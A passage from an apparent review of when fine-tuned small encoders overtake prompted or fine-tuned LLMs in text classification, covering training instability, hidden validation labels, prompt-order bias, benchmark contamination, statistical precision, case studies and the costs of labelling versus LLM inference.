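where *t* counts the updates so far, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999. This factor is about 0.15 at the tenth update and 0.31 at the hundredth. BERT's original code omits it, which makes the tenth step more than six times too large. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, list several widely used software libraries that copied the omission. Without the correction, 48% of their runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. On a small dataset, training may end before the steps have shrunk to the right size.

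Models trained on small datasets also get fewer updates for the same number of passes over the data. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 labels each and trained 25 models on each. With the usual three passes, many more runs failed than with the full datasets. When they made as many updates as on the full datasets, only one of the 75 runs failed. Training on few labels can therefore be stable, although the average scores were still lower than with all the labels.

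They recommend the corrected version of Adam, a small learning rate and 20 passes through the training data. These settings raised the average on RTE from 50.9% to 67.3%. On CoLA, the grammar task, they cut the standard deviation from 25.6 points to 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues show how much leaving an encoder's training settings untuned can exaggerate an LLM's lead. They trained BERT-large on 1,000 labels per task, always with the corrected Adam. The table compares training for three passes over the data with training for longer after resetting the top few pretrained layers to random weights.

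| Task (classes) | Labels per class | Three passes | Longer training, top layers reset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 500 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 1.5 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (2) | 500 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 3.5 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (2) | 500 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 3.6 |
| MNLI, inference (3) | 333 | 52.2 | 68.8 | 16.6 |

On MNLI, training for longer, with no other change, gave a score of 67.5. If an LLM scored 60, the small model would need more than 1,000 labels to match it when trained for three passes, but fewer than 1,000 with the better settings.

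Some comparisons are less affected. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability with BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large was more stable than BERT-large. Uddin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for 768 updates no matter how few labels it had, so it went through a set of 64 examples 384 times. But when they trained all its weights together with a new head, the lower of the two learning rates they tried usually worked best, so an even lower rate might have raised its scores.

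An encoder can also start with a low score because class frequencies differ between the training and test sets. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) reports that in a set of Amharic social-media posts, 52% of the training posts were neutral but 67% of the test posts were negative. A simple classifier trained on few of these labels mostly predicted "neutral" and scored near zero on the test set. An LLM used without labels would not learn this bias, so the mismatch would raise the crossover.

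### Labels that the count leaves out

Researchers often choose the prompt and the training settings with a large validation set. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well researchers can make these choices without one.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, up to the size of GPT-3, with five labelled examples for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. It chose among about a dozen prompts by hiding each example in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and gained only 20 to 40% of the possible improvement over an average prompt. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly improve the choice. Results were similar on three classification tasks.

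Training settings were just as hard to choose. Perez and colleagues trained an encoder on 32 labels for each of eight tasks, using a method that requires choosing when to stop training and how many words to hide. The best settings averaged 77.2, random settings 73.9 and settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 labels 73.0. The results for the best prompts and settings are upper limits, since Perez and colleagues chose those prompts and settings by their scores on the evaluation data. Still, a few dozen labels were too few to make these choices well.

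Suppose researchers train an encoder on 100 labelled abstracts from the library's seven fields and use another 1,000 to choose its settings. They report only the 100 training labels, or 14 per class, but the result required all 1,100, or 157 per class. If the encoder overtakes an untrained LLM at this point, the true crossover is 11 times the reported one.

The omission can also reverse a comparison between two trained models. On the invented learning curve for the library, an ordinary encoder scores about 60 with 100 labels and 80 with 700. A new method that scores 75 with "100 labels" appears to be 15 points ahead. But anyone with 1,100 labels could train the ordinary encoder on 900, keep 200 for validation and score over 80.

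A fixed validation set also distorts the shape of the curve. Uddin and colleagues used 1,024 development labels on all but one dataset, so their results there for 64 and 512 training labels took 1,088 and 1,536 labels in total. The second total is only 1.4 times the first, although the training set is eight times as large. The extra labels also favour the trained model in a comparison with zero-shot prompting. The effect can be severe. When Iqbal and colleagues chose settings within a budget of 100 labels, DeBERTa did no better than guessing on CLINC150.

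### The order of examples and the bias towards some labels

The LLM's score also varies with the examples in its prompt and their order. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews in the prompt. Changing only the reviews and their order moved its accuracy between near chance and near the best published results, and changing the order alone could raise it from 54.3% to 93.4%. BERT-large scored 91.2 on the same task with 1,000 labels and good settings. It would therefore need very few labels to overtake GPT-3 with the worst order, but more than 1,000 to overtake it with the best.

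Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three biases. The model favoured the class with the most examples in the prompt, the class that appeared last in the prompt, and classes whose names are common in ordinary text. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. On DBPedia, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two classes were equally common.

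They also found a correction that needs no labels. They replaced the review with "N/A", which should be neither positive nor negative, and one prompt still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing each class's probability by its value for "N/A" removes this bias:

$$q_c \propto \frac{p_c}{p_c^{\text{N/A}}}$$

For example, if a review gets 58% for positive and 42% for negative, the corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

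It doesn't remove the effect of order, though. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that scores still varied widely between orders after applying it. Using a larger model reduced this variation on only some tasks. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The best orders for one model did not help predict the best orders for another.

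Newer models' results still vary with the choice and order of the examples in the prompt, though less than older models' do. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, using two examples per class on the classification tasks. Averaged over all models and tasks, the standard deviation was 2.0 points when they changed the order of the examples and 2.3 when they changed the examples themselves. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than 11 of the 14 open models. Li and colleagues could find a good order with about 250 labelled development examples, but that is far more than the 8 to 28 examples in the prompts, and enough to train an encoder.

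The bias towards common labels also appears in models newer than GPT-3. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o sorted 153 students into two learning styles based on their chats with an AI. With examples in the prompt, it correctly identified 112 of the 114 students in the larger group and none of the 39 in the smaller one. The chats may contain little information about learning style, in which case no model could do well. In multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a preference for well-known answers that didn't shrink as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had it too.

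The wording of the task can matter much more than the order of examples. In *Augur* (2026), three recent LLMs classified 50 cases about reactions to product and policy changes. Given only the label names, they chose "mitigate" 33 to 36 times, although it was right 10 times. Adding definitions of the labels cut this to 16 to 19 and raised accuracy by 24 to 34 points:

| Model | Names only | With definitions |
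|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 62% | 78% |

The fine-tuned model was significantly better than all three untrained models when the prompts gave only the label names, but not significantly different from any of them when the prompts included definitions. Fifty cases is a small sample, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A crossover measured against an LLM that got only the label names may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

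A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *BAIT* (2026) queried six leading models at temperature 0, the setting that should always pick the most probable token, and the outputs still varied. It reports each zero-shot score as the average of six runs.

### Benchmarks that the LLM may have seen

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared datasets released before and after each LLM's training data was collected. They distinguish between leaks of the test texts with their answers into the pretraining data and leaks of labelled training examples of the same task. In the second case, the evaluation is not zero-shot even though the model has never seen the test set.

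Li and Flanigan tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, for 192 combinations. Models beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common class, significantly more often on datasets that predated their training data. Li and Flanigan also asked the models to write out training examples for each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for all nine datasets released before 2021. In 51 combinations, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no such examples. The model beat the majority baseline significantly in only one of these 51.

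That last result is less bad for LLMs than it sounds, because most of the 51 combinations involve older, weaker models. Few of the datasets were newer than the more recent models. The newer datasets might also have been harder, although fine-tuned models did equally well on old and new ones. A model's failure to write out examples also proves little, since several of the models couldn't follow such a request at all.

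The size of the effect is harder to establish than its existence. Li and Flanigan found 33 examples of RTE in the data used to turn LLaMA into Vicuna, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But Alpaca, another model based on LLaMA, gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples, so other parts of the training can raise scores just as much.

Later comparisons contain similar hints. Pecher and colleagues believe some of their datasets were in the LLMs' pretraining data, and the LLMs were much more competitive on those. For instance, LLaMA-3 with examples in its prompt matched the encoders on SNIPS but did much worse on AG News. Test texts can also leak through another dataset. Some HWU64 test requests appear in MASSIVE, a collection of voice commands. When Iqbal and colleagues removed these requests, one decision model's advantage over its base model was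 no longer clear.

Old public benchmarks favour the LLM because its training data can include the benchmark's own examples and labels. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia in 2018, before many of these datasets existed. A recent LLM is trained on a huge crawl of the web, which includes copies of the datasets and papers that quote examples and explain the annotation rules. Its instruction training may also include the labelled training sets. For Banking77, that would give the LLM up to 10,003 labelled examples that the comparison leaves out, although it counts all of the encoder's. The LLM has no such advantage on categories that a company has invented itself, so the encoder would probably need fewer labels to match it there than the benchmark suggests.

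However, contamination can't be the whole explanation for good LLM scores. Banking77 has been public since 2020, but the open LLMs that Rafe and Das tested in 2026 still scored 12 points below a trained encoder on it, so if they had seen its labels, they learned little from them.

### How precisely a test set can locate the crossover

A test set is a sample, so a model's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* texts, the 95% interval is roughly

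$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model classifies 80% of 1,000 test texts correctly, the standard error is 0.0126, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 2.5 percentage points. With 250 texts, it would be ± 5 points. *Train After You Measure* tested its baseline on 135 e-mails, so the baseline's accuracy could be anywhere between 65% and 80%.

Uncertainty in an LLM's score gives a wider range for the crossover where the encoder's learning curve is flatter. The library's encoder rises from 55 to 66 between 70 and 140 labels, but only from 76 to 80 between 350 and 700. The ranges below treat these scores as accuracies and, for now, as exact. If an LLM scores 60 on 1,000 test abstracts, its interval is 57 to 63, and the crossover lies between 83 and 121 labels (12 to 17 per class). If the LLM scores 78, its interval is 75.4 to 80.6. The best estimate of the crossover is then 525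 labels (75 per class), but it could be as low as 340 (about 48 per class) or above 700 (100 per class).

Testing both models on the same texts gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy, because texts that both get wrong don't affect the difference. The precision depends on how often exactly one model is right. If this happens on 10% of 1,000 texts and the models are equally accurate, the interval for the difference is about ± 2 points. If each model had 80% accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 texts, the interval would be ± 3.5 points. Halving either interval takes four times as many test texts.

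Macro-F1 can be even less precise. The library's test set has 15 economics abstracts, so classifying one more of them correctly can raise macro-F1 by over a point.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows how uncertain a crossover point can be. It compares Laya, the open decision model, with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same labels. Laya led by 21.1 points with 5% of the data (95% interval 17.6 to 24.5) and by 0.9 points with all of it (−1.5 to 3.4). The interval included zero from 75% of the data upwards, so the TF-IDF classifier may have overtaken Laya anywhere in that range or not at all.

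### What a trustworthy comparison would include

A comparison that avoided these problems would have the following features:

- **A full count of labels.** Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced a prompt, a setting or the design of the method. The simplest way is to fix a total and take the validation labels out of it.
- **A well-trained encoder.** It needs the corrected version of Adam and enough updates at every training size. Zhang and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 runs, and each should also use a new sample of labels, since Pecher and colleagues found that allowing for the spread between runs doubled or tripled the crossover on average.
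- **A fair prompt.** The LLM should get the same label definitions as the annotators, and several sets and orders of examples. The researchers should report the average over these, not the best.
- **Fresh data.** At least one dataset should have texts and labels that nobody published before the LLM's training data was collected.
- **A crossover with a range.** Both models should answer the same test texts, preferably several thousand, and the researchers should give an interval for the difference at each training size.

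The rerun by Iqbal and colleagues comes closest to giving reliable label counts. They counted validation labels as part of the labelling budget and reported the number of labels at which one model overtakes another as a range. But all five datasets had been public for years, so Jev and Qwen could have been trained on them.

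## Results from specialised tasks, and the cost of each approach

An LLM may already have seen the answers to a public benchmark. Two comparisons from 2026 avoid this problem by using unpublished labels, one for a single person's e-mails and the other for a company's own patent categories. Other researchers have compared small and large models on citations, bug reports and app reviews. One such task can show that a general claim has an exception, but not how common exceptions are. Most of these researchers also used a single training-set size, so their results show which model did better at that size, but not at what size the lead changes.

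### Private e-mails and patents

In *Train After You Measure*, Federico Lucca trained models on 50 to 587 e-mails from one inbox and tested them on 135 others. The small model was TF-IDF with logistic regression. The larger ones were Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, two open typed decision models, which Lucca fine-tuned with LoRA. Each model classified messages by type and urgency and made three yes-or-no decisions that control an e-mail assistant: whether the message needs a reply, whether it needs action within 48 hours and whether it is noise. Lucca registered five predictions before fine-tuning, which prevented Lucca from choosing favourable comparisons afterwards.

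The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three columns average the three yes-or-no decisions.

| Training labels | Type: TF-IDF | Type: 0.8B | Type: 4B | Decisions: TF-IDF | Decisions: 0.8B | Decisions: 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 52.6 | 53.3 | – | 75.6 | 65.7 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| 300 | 73.3 | 77.8 | – | 89.8 | 87.7 | – |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
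| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 |

Lucca predicted that the 4B model would lead TF-IDF on message type by at least 3 points at every training size of 300 labels or more. It led by 2.6 points with 400 labels and 3.3 with 587. Each test e-mail counts for 0.74 points, so the 400-label result fell short of the prediction by the equivalent of about half an e-mail. The test set is too small to tell whether any model is better at classifying message type. On the three decisions, TF-IDF was ahead of both larger models at every size.

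The 4B model did better on rare types of message. With all the labels, its macro-F1 was 58.1, against 40.6 for TF-IDF, which never predicted the two rarest types, offers and spam. The training e-mails included only 7 offers and 8 spam messages. But the test set had just one offer and two spam messages, so part of the gain depends on two e-mails. Lucca doesn't say how many types there were, so the number of labels per class is unknown.

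The LLM did worse in an earlier registered test. Lucca fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B on message type alone and used cross-validation on all 722 e-mails, which gives a much larger test. TF-IDF led at every size, by 1.8 to 7.3 points. One likely reason is that the owner's decisions depend a lot on who sent the message. TF-IDF can learn this from the sender's address, while an LLM learns nothing about one person's contacts from pretraining. Lucca didn't test this explanation.

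*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) compares models at sorting patents into five categories of data storage and networking, with 1,481 patents for training (about 296 per class) and 371 for validation. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with LoRA and a new output layer, scored 86.0, and PatentBERT, an encoder adapted to patents, scored 85.4. That difference is about two of the 400 test patents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.3 with five examples in its prompt and 78.5 with none.

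On a public set where each patent can have several of 14 categories, PatentBERT scored 80.1 after training on 1,731 patents (124 per category), compared with 78.5 for the same Llama model. The Llama scores are less reliable than they look, because Yousefiramandi and Cooney left out runs that failed to learn, which were one of four on the five-class task and three of four on the 14-category task.

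The near tie fits the learning curves from Iqbal and colleagues, in which the LLM's lead had mostly disappeared by 167 labels per class. The new output layer doesn't use the class names, which may also have reduced Llama's advantage. Training an LLM to write the class name isn't automatically better, though. Mistral-7B scored between 75.3 and 85.0 on the five-class task depending only on the answer format.

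### Citations, bug reports and emotions

Scientists cite a paper for different reasons, for example to give background or because they use its method. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, prompted eight open LLMs with 8 to 20 billion parameters to identify the reason for a citation. They compared these models with SciBERT and SPECTER, two encoders pretrained on scientific text, which they fine-tuned on each benchmark's training set. The scores are macro-F1.

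| Benchmark (classes) | Test sentences | SciBERT | SPECTER | Best prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-ARC (6) | 92 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| SciCite (3) | 1,466 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 75.8 |

The LLMs got at most six labelled examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of model learns more from a label. Bezerra and Amancio also quote results from Koloveas and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter LLM on the same benchmarks. It scored 68.5 and 86.8 on the full test sets. The encoders scored about the same, which suggests that training matters more here than size.

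*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) also found no detectable difference between a small and a large model. The study used 16,000 bug reports from the Eclipse software project, 4,000 for each of four severity levels. CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 51.8. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned with QLoRA, reached 52.6, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +3.2 points. The best TF-IDF model, trained on 12,800 of the labelled reports, scored 48.9. The two LLMs that were not fine-tuned scored 30.5 and 32.1.

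Inconsistent labels may be limiting both trained models. Kanatov and colleagues cite a finding that about half of duplicate bug reports have different severity labels. A larger model can't learn a distinction that the people who filed the reports didn't make consistently. The training method may also have hurt Llama's performance, because the model had to learn to predict the whole bug report as well as the six or seven tokens of the answer.

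The balanced test set could also hide a real difference. Major bugs are far more common in practice than trivial ones, and when Kanatov and colleagues reweighted the results to reflect this, they estimated a lead of 5.5 points for Llama. They assumed that each model's error rates within each class would stay the same, and had no realistic test set to check this.

Rare classes also decide the result in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026). Its dataset has 1,090 sentences, each with up to three of nine labels (eight emotions and "neutral"). Each training set held about 840 sentences, or 94 per label, but some labels are much rarer than others. Gemini-3.5-Flash reached a macro-F1 of 64.2 when its prompt included the annotation guidelines and up to five labelled sentences per emotion. The best of nine encoders, BERT-base, reached 45.0 with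 a separate classifier for each label.

The table gives the F1 score for seven of the nine labels. The third column shows RoBERTa-large's scores after Motger and colleagues added reviews written by Claude Opus 4.6 to the training data and gave more weight to rare emotions.

| Label (human-labelled sentences) | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large with extra reviews | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy (371) | 78.4 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
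| Trust (152) | 64.4 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Neutral (88) | 38.4 | 50.7 | 66.1 |
| Surprise (54) | 10.4 | 34.6 | 30.1 |
| Disgust (50) | 26.1 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| Anger (27) | 20.7 | 50.1 | 62.8 |
| Fear (24) | 16.2 | 41.0 | 42.2 |

Gemini leads BERT by only 4 points on joy but by 42 on anger. The gap is wider on anger because BERT has to learn that category from about 20 sentences, while Gemini can already recognise it.

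The encoders were probably undertrained as well. They got only about 320 weight updates, from three passes over the training data in batches of 8, while Iqbal and colleagues used a minimum of 500. DeBERTa-v3-large, usually one of the best encoders, scored 13.0 with a single classifier for all the labels. Longer training might have narrowed the gap without any more labelled examples.

LLMs don't outperform fine-tuned encoders on every emotion task. Meinert and Koufakou (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, compared a Llama model with published results for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of emotion datasets. With no examples in the prompt, Llama did consistently worse than RoBERTa. Adding examples helped a lot on several datasets, but not on all. The choice of LLM probably explains part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B also scored below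 the best encoder on the app reviews, at only 38.9.

*Call My Big Sibling (CMBS)* (Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) is a wider comparison, covering nine sentiment datasets and four topic datasets. It found that fine-tuned LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters tied with small models or beat them moderately, but needed far more computing.

### Price and speed

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the price of running fine-tuned encoders with that of prompting GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The encoders ran on a rented server with two processor cores and no graphics card. The table shows macro-F1 and the January 2026 price per thousand texts for the best encoder on each dataset and for Claude with no examples in its prompt.

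| Dataset (classes) | Encoder | Price per thousand | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Price per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews (2) | 94.8 | $0.03 | 96.5 | $1.17 |
| SST-2, short film reviews (2) | 94.4 | $0.01 | 91.8 | $0.33 |
| AG News, topics (4) | 94.6 | $0.01 | 91.4 | $0.44 |
| DBPedia, kinds of thing (14) | 99.4 | $0.01 | 98.8 | $0.75 |

Claude costs roughly 35 to 70 times as much per text, and adding examples to the prompt widens the gap. On AG News, the added examples raised Claude's price from $0.44 to $1.27 per thousand texts and slightly lowered its score.

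These encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labels, so their scores don't apply to somebody with a few hundred. The prices still apply, because the number of training labels doesn't change the cost of running an encoder. Valdes Gonzalez assumes that the server is always busy, but at the quoted rates, leaving it on all month costs about $137 even if no texts arrive. Claude would cost less than that for somebody with 500 texts a day, though saving the texts up and starting the server once a night would be cheaper still.

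The next table shows the average or median time per text. The hardware differs between rows, so the times are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Small model | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail type | TF-IDF: 0.7 ms | Tev1-4B, fine-tuned: 1,681 ms |
| Bug severity, on a laptop | CodeBERT: 49 ms | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned: 1,310 ms |
| Patents | ModernBERT: 11 ms | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned: 530 ms |
| Emotions in app reviews | RoBERTa-large: 1.1 ms | Gemini-3.5-Flash: 1,210 ms |
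| News topics | RoBERTa: 189 ms | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 1,435 ms |

An LLM can be faster than an encoder. On the long IMDB reviews, RoBERTa took 622 ms on its two processor cores, while GPT-4o answered in 345 ms. A good graphics card also speeds up an LLM. In the citation tests, Llama 3.1 8B took only about 20 ms per sentence.

Bezerra and Amancio found that LLMs that write out their reasoning before answering took 22 to 653 times as long as the fastest LLM that answered directly, and were no more accurate. The slowest, Phi-4-reasoning, took about 12 seconds per sentence.

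Training times differ less than running times. CodeBERT took 23 minutes to train on the 16,000 bug reports and Llama 3 took three hours, though Kanatov and colleagues didn't record which graphics card they used for CodeBERT. With a few hundred labels, either model would train in minutes, and the labels would usually cost far more than the computing.

### When more labels cost less than an LLM

Suppose the library from the earlier examples already has 140 labelled abstracts. Its encoder scores 66, and an LLM with a zero-shot prompt scores 72. On the library's invented learning curve, the encoder would score 76 with 350 labels. The library needs 210 more training labels to reach that score, plus another 90 labels for validation. If an annotator earns $30 an hour and labels one abstract a minute, each label costs $0.50 and the 300 new labels cost $150.

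The LLM reads 350 tokens per request (250 for the abstract and 100 for the instructions) and writes 5. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that comes to $0.001125 per abstract. An encoder might cost $0.00003, about the same as for the IMDB reviews. The number of abstracts from which labelling becomes cheaper is then

$$N = \frac{\text{extra labels} \times \text{price per label}}{\text{LLM price per text} - \text{encoder price per text}} = \frac{300 \times 0.50}{0.001125 - 0.00003} \approx 137{,}000$$

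A database that receives 10,000 abstracts a day would recover the cost in two weeks. A library that receives 500 a day would need nine months, so it might prefer to pay for the LLM unless it wants the four extra points of accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Change | Abstracts needed before labelling is cheaper |
|---|---|
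| None | 137,000 |
| A specialist has to label, at $5 per abstract | 1.4 million |
| The LLM costs a tenth as much | 1.8 million |
| Every prompt includes 28 labelled abstracts, four per field | 6,800 |

The last row favours the encoder most, because the examples add about 7,000 tokens to each LLM request. But they might raise the LLM's score above the encoder's, and the library would then have to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra cost. The examples would cost less with a provider that charges less for repeated text.

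If LLM prices keep falling, fewer users will save money by labelling. Even at the current price of $1.125 per thousand texts, somebody with 20,000 texts in total can classify them all with an LLM for $22.50, the price of 45 labels.

### Training an encoder on an LLM's labels

A third option is to use the LLM as the annotator. The library has an LLM label 10,000 unread abstracts, trains an encoder on the results and then runs only the encoder. At the price above, the LLM's labels cost $11.25. The library still needs some human labels to test the encoder, and 300 of them cost $150, which is more than the LLM's labels cost.

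The encoder can also learn from the LLM's probabilities instead of its final answers. This is called knowledge distillation, with the LLM as the teacher and the encoder as the student. Yousefiramandi and Cooney used it to train ModernBERT on the outputs of their fine-tuned Llama, by minimising

$$L = 0.7\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\right) + 0.3\,\mathrm{CE}$$

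KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and CE is the ordinary loss on the human labels. Both models divide their raw scores by τ = 4 before computing the probabilities in the first term. If Llama gives one class a raw score of 8 and another a score of 4, the division makes the first class 2.7 times as probable as the second instead of 55 times, so the student also learns which wrong class came close.

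On the five-class patent task, the student scored 84.5 and ran about 50 times as fast as its teacher, which scored 87.3. But ModernBERT scored 85.2 when trained on the human labels alone, so the teacher gave it no visible benefit. On the 14-category task, the student scored 85.1, compared with 80.6 for ordinary training. That gain is hard to trust, because the same Llama set-up scored 78.5 in one series of runs and 85.8 in another. The student also had all the human labels on both tasks, so the experiment can't show how many of them a teacher could replace.

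### How many human labels an LLM replaces

Bezerra and Amancio cite an early estimate by Wang and colleagues (2021), who found that labels from GPT-3 cost 50 to 96% less than human labels for the same performance. This estimate does not directly measure how many labels are needed.

Loukas and colleagues added seven bank questions written by GPT-4 to each class. By linear interpolation on the encoder's learning curve, these helped the encoder roughly as much as 1.4 real questions per class would have.

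The voice-command results in Vajjala and Shimangaud support the same conclusion. An encoder trained on 180 human-labelled commands beat zero-shot GPT-4 by a wider margin than a classifier trained on about 13,500 LLM-written ones did. The two classifiers were of different kinds, so the LLM-written commands may be somewhat more useful than this comparison suggests.

Generated texts are most useful where real examples are very rare. Motger and colleagues raised RoBERTa-large's macro-F1 from 38.7 to 54.1 by adding up to 50 generated reviews per emotion. Without these reviews, the model never predicted anger, fear or surprise. Going from 50 to 350 reviews per emotion added only 1.5 points. Three people labelled 100 of the generated reviews without knowing which emotion Claude had been asked for, and their labels agreed closely with the intended ones (an F1 of 94.5). The added reviews also gave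 the model more weight updates, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

### How the LLM's errors carry over

Random errors in the LLM's labels reduce an encoder's accuracy fairly little. If the LLM mislabels 20% of physics abstracts and spreads the errors evenly over the other six fields, 80% of similar physics abstracts still have the label "physics" and only about 3% have each of the other labels. An encoder with enough examples will learn to predict "physics", and can become more accurate than the LLM that labelled its training data.

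Systematic errors are worse, and the encoder can amplify them. If the LLM labels 70% of biophysics abstracts as biology when the library counts them as physics, an encoder that picks the most probable field may label nearly all of them as biology. Training on more abstracts labelled by the same LLM would only make the encoder more confident in the wrong answer.

Such errors can be large. Untrained Llama 3 labelled 1,276 of 2,000 test bug reports as minor, although only 491 were, and it found 16% of the critical ones. Some of the "minor" labels may not have been the model's own answers, because the software recorded "minor" whenever it couldn't find a severity in the reply. An encoder trained on these labels would still learn to treat most critical bugs as less serious. An unstated annotation convention would cause the same kind of error, because the LLM would break it in the same way each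 time.

Agreement between an LLM's answers is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. Nishikawa and Koshiba (2024), cited by Bezerra and Amancio, found that GPT's labels for citations were at least as consistent as human labels but less accurate. Comparing a few hundred of the LLM's labels with human labels, class by class, would reveal the larger systematic errors before the encoder is trained on them.

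### Sending only the difficult texts to an LLM

Andrade and colleagues combine the two kinds of model differently. They train an encoder on human labels and use it to classify every text. If the highest probability it gives any class is below a chosen threshold, an LLM classifies the text instead. They report that the combination scores significantly higher than the encoder alone and about as high as an LLM, at a fraction of the LLM's cost. If the library sent a fifth of its abstracts to the LLM, it would pay about $0.26 per thousand abstracts, instead of $1.13 if it sent them all.

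This works only if the encoder's probabilities show which answers are likely to be wrong, and the probabilities of an encoder trained on few labels may not. In the experiment by Iqbal and colleagues, DeBERTa's probabilities on CLINC150 were so low that a 50% threshold would have sent most of the texts to the LLM, including many that DeBERTa had classified correctly. The LLM must also be more accurate than the encoder on the texts it receives. An untrained LLM would probably have made the bug-severity results worse, since it scored about 20 points below CodeBERT overall.
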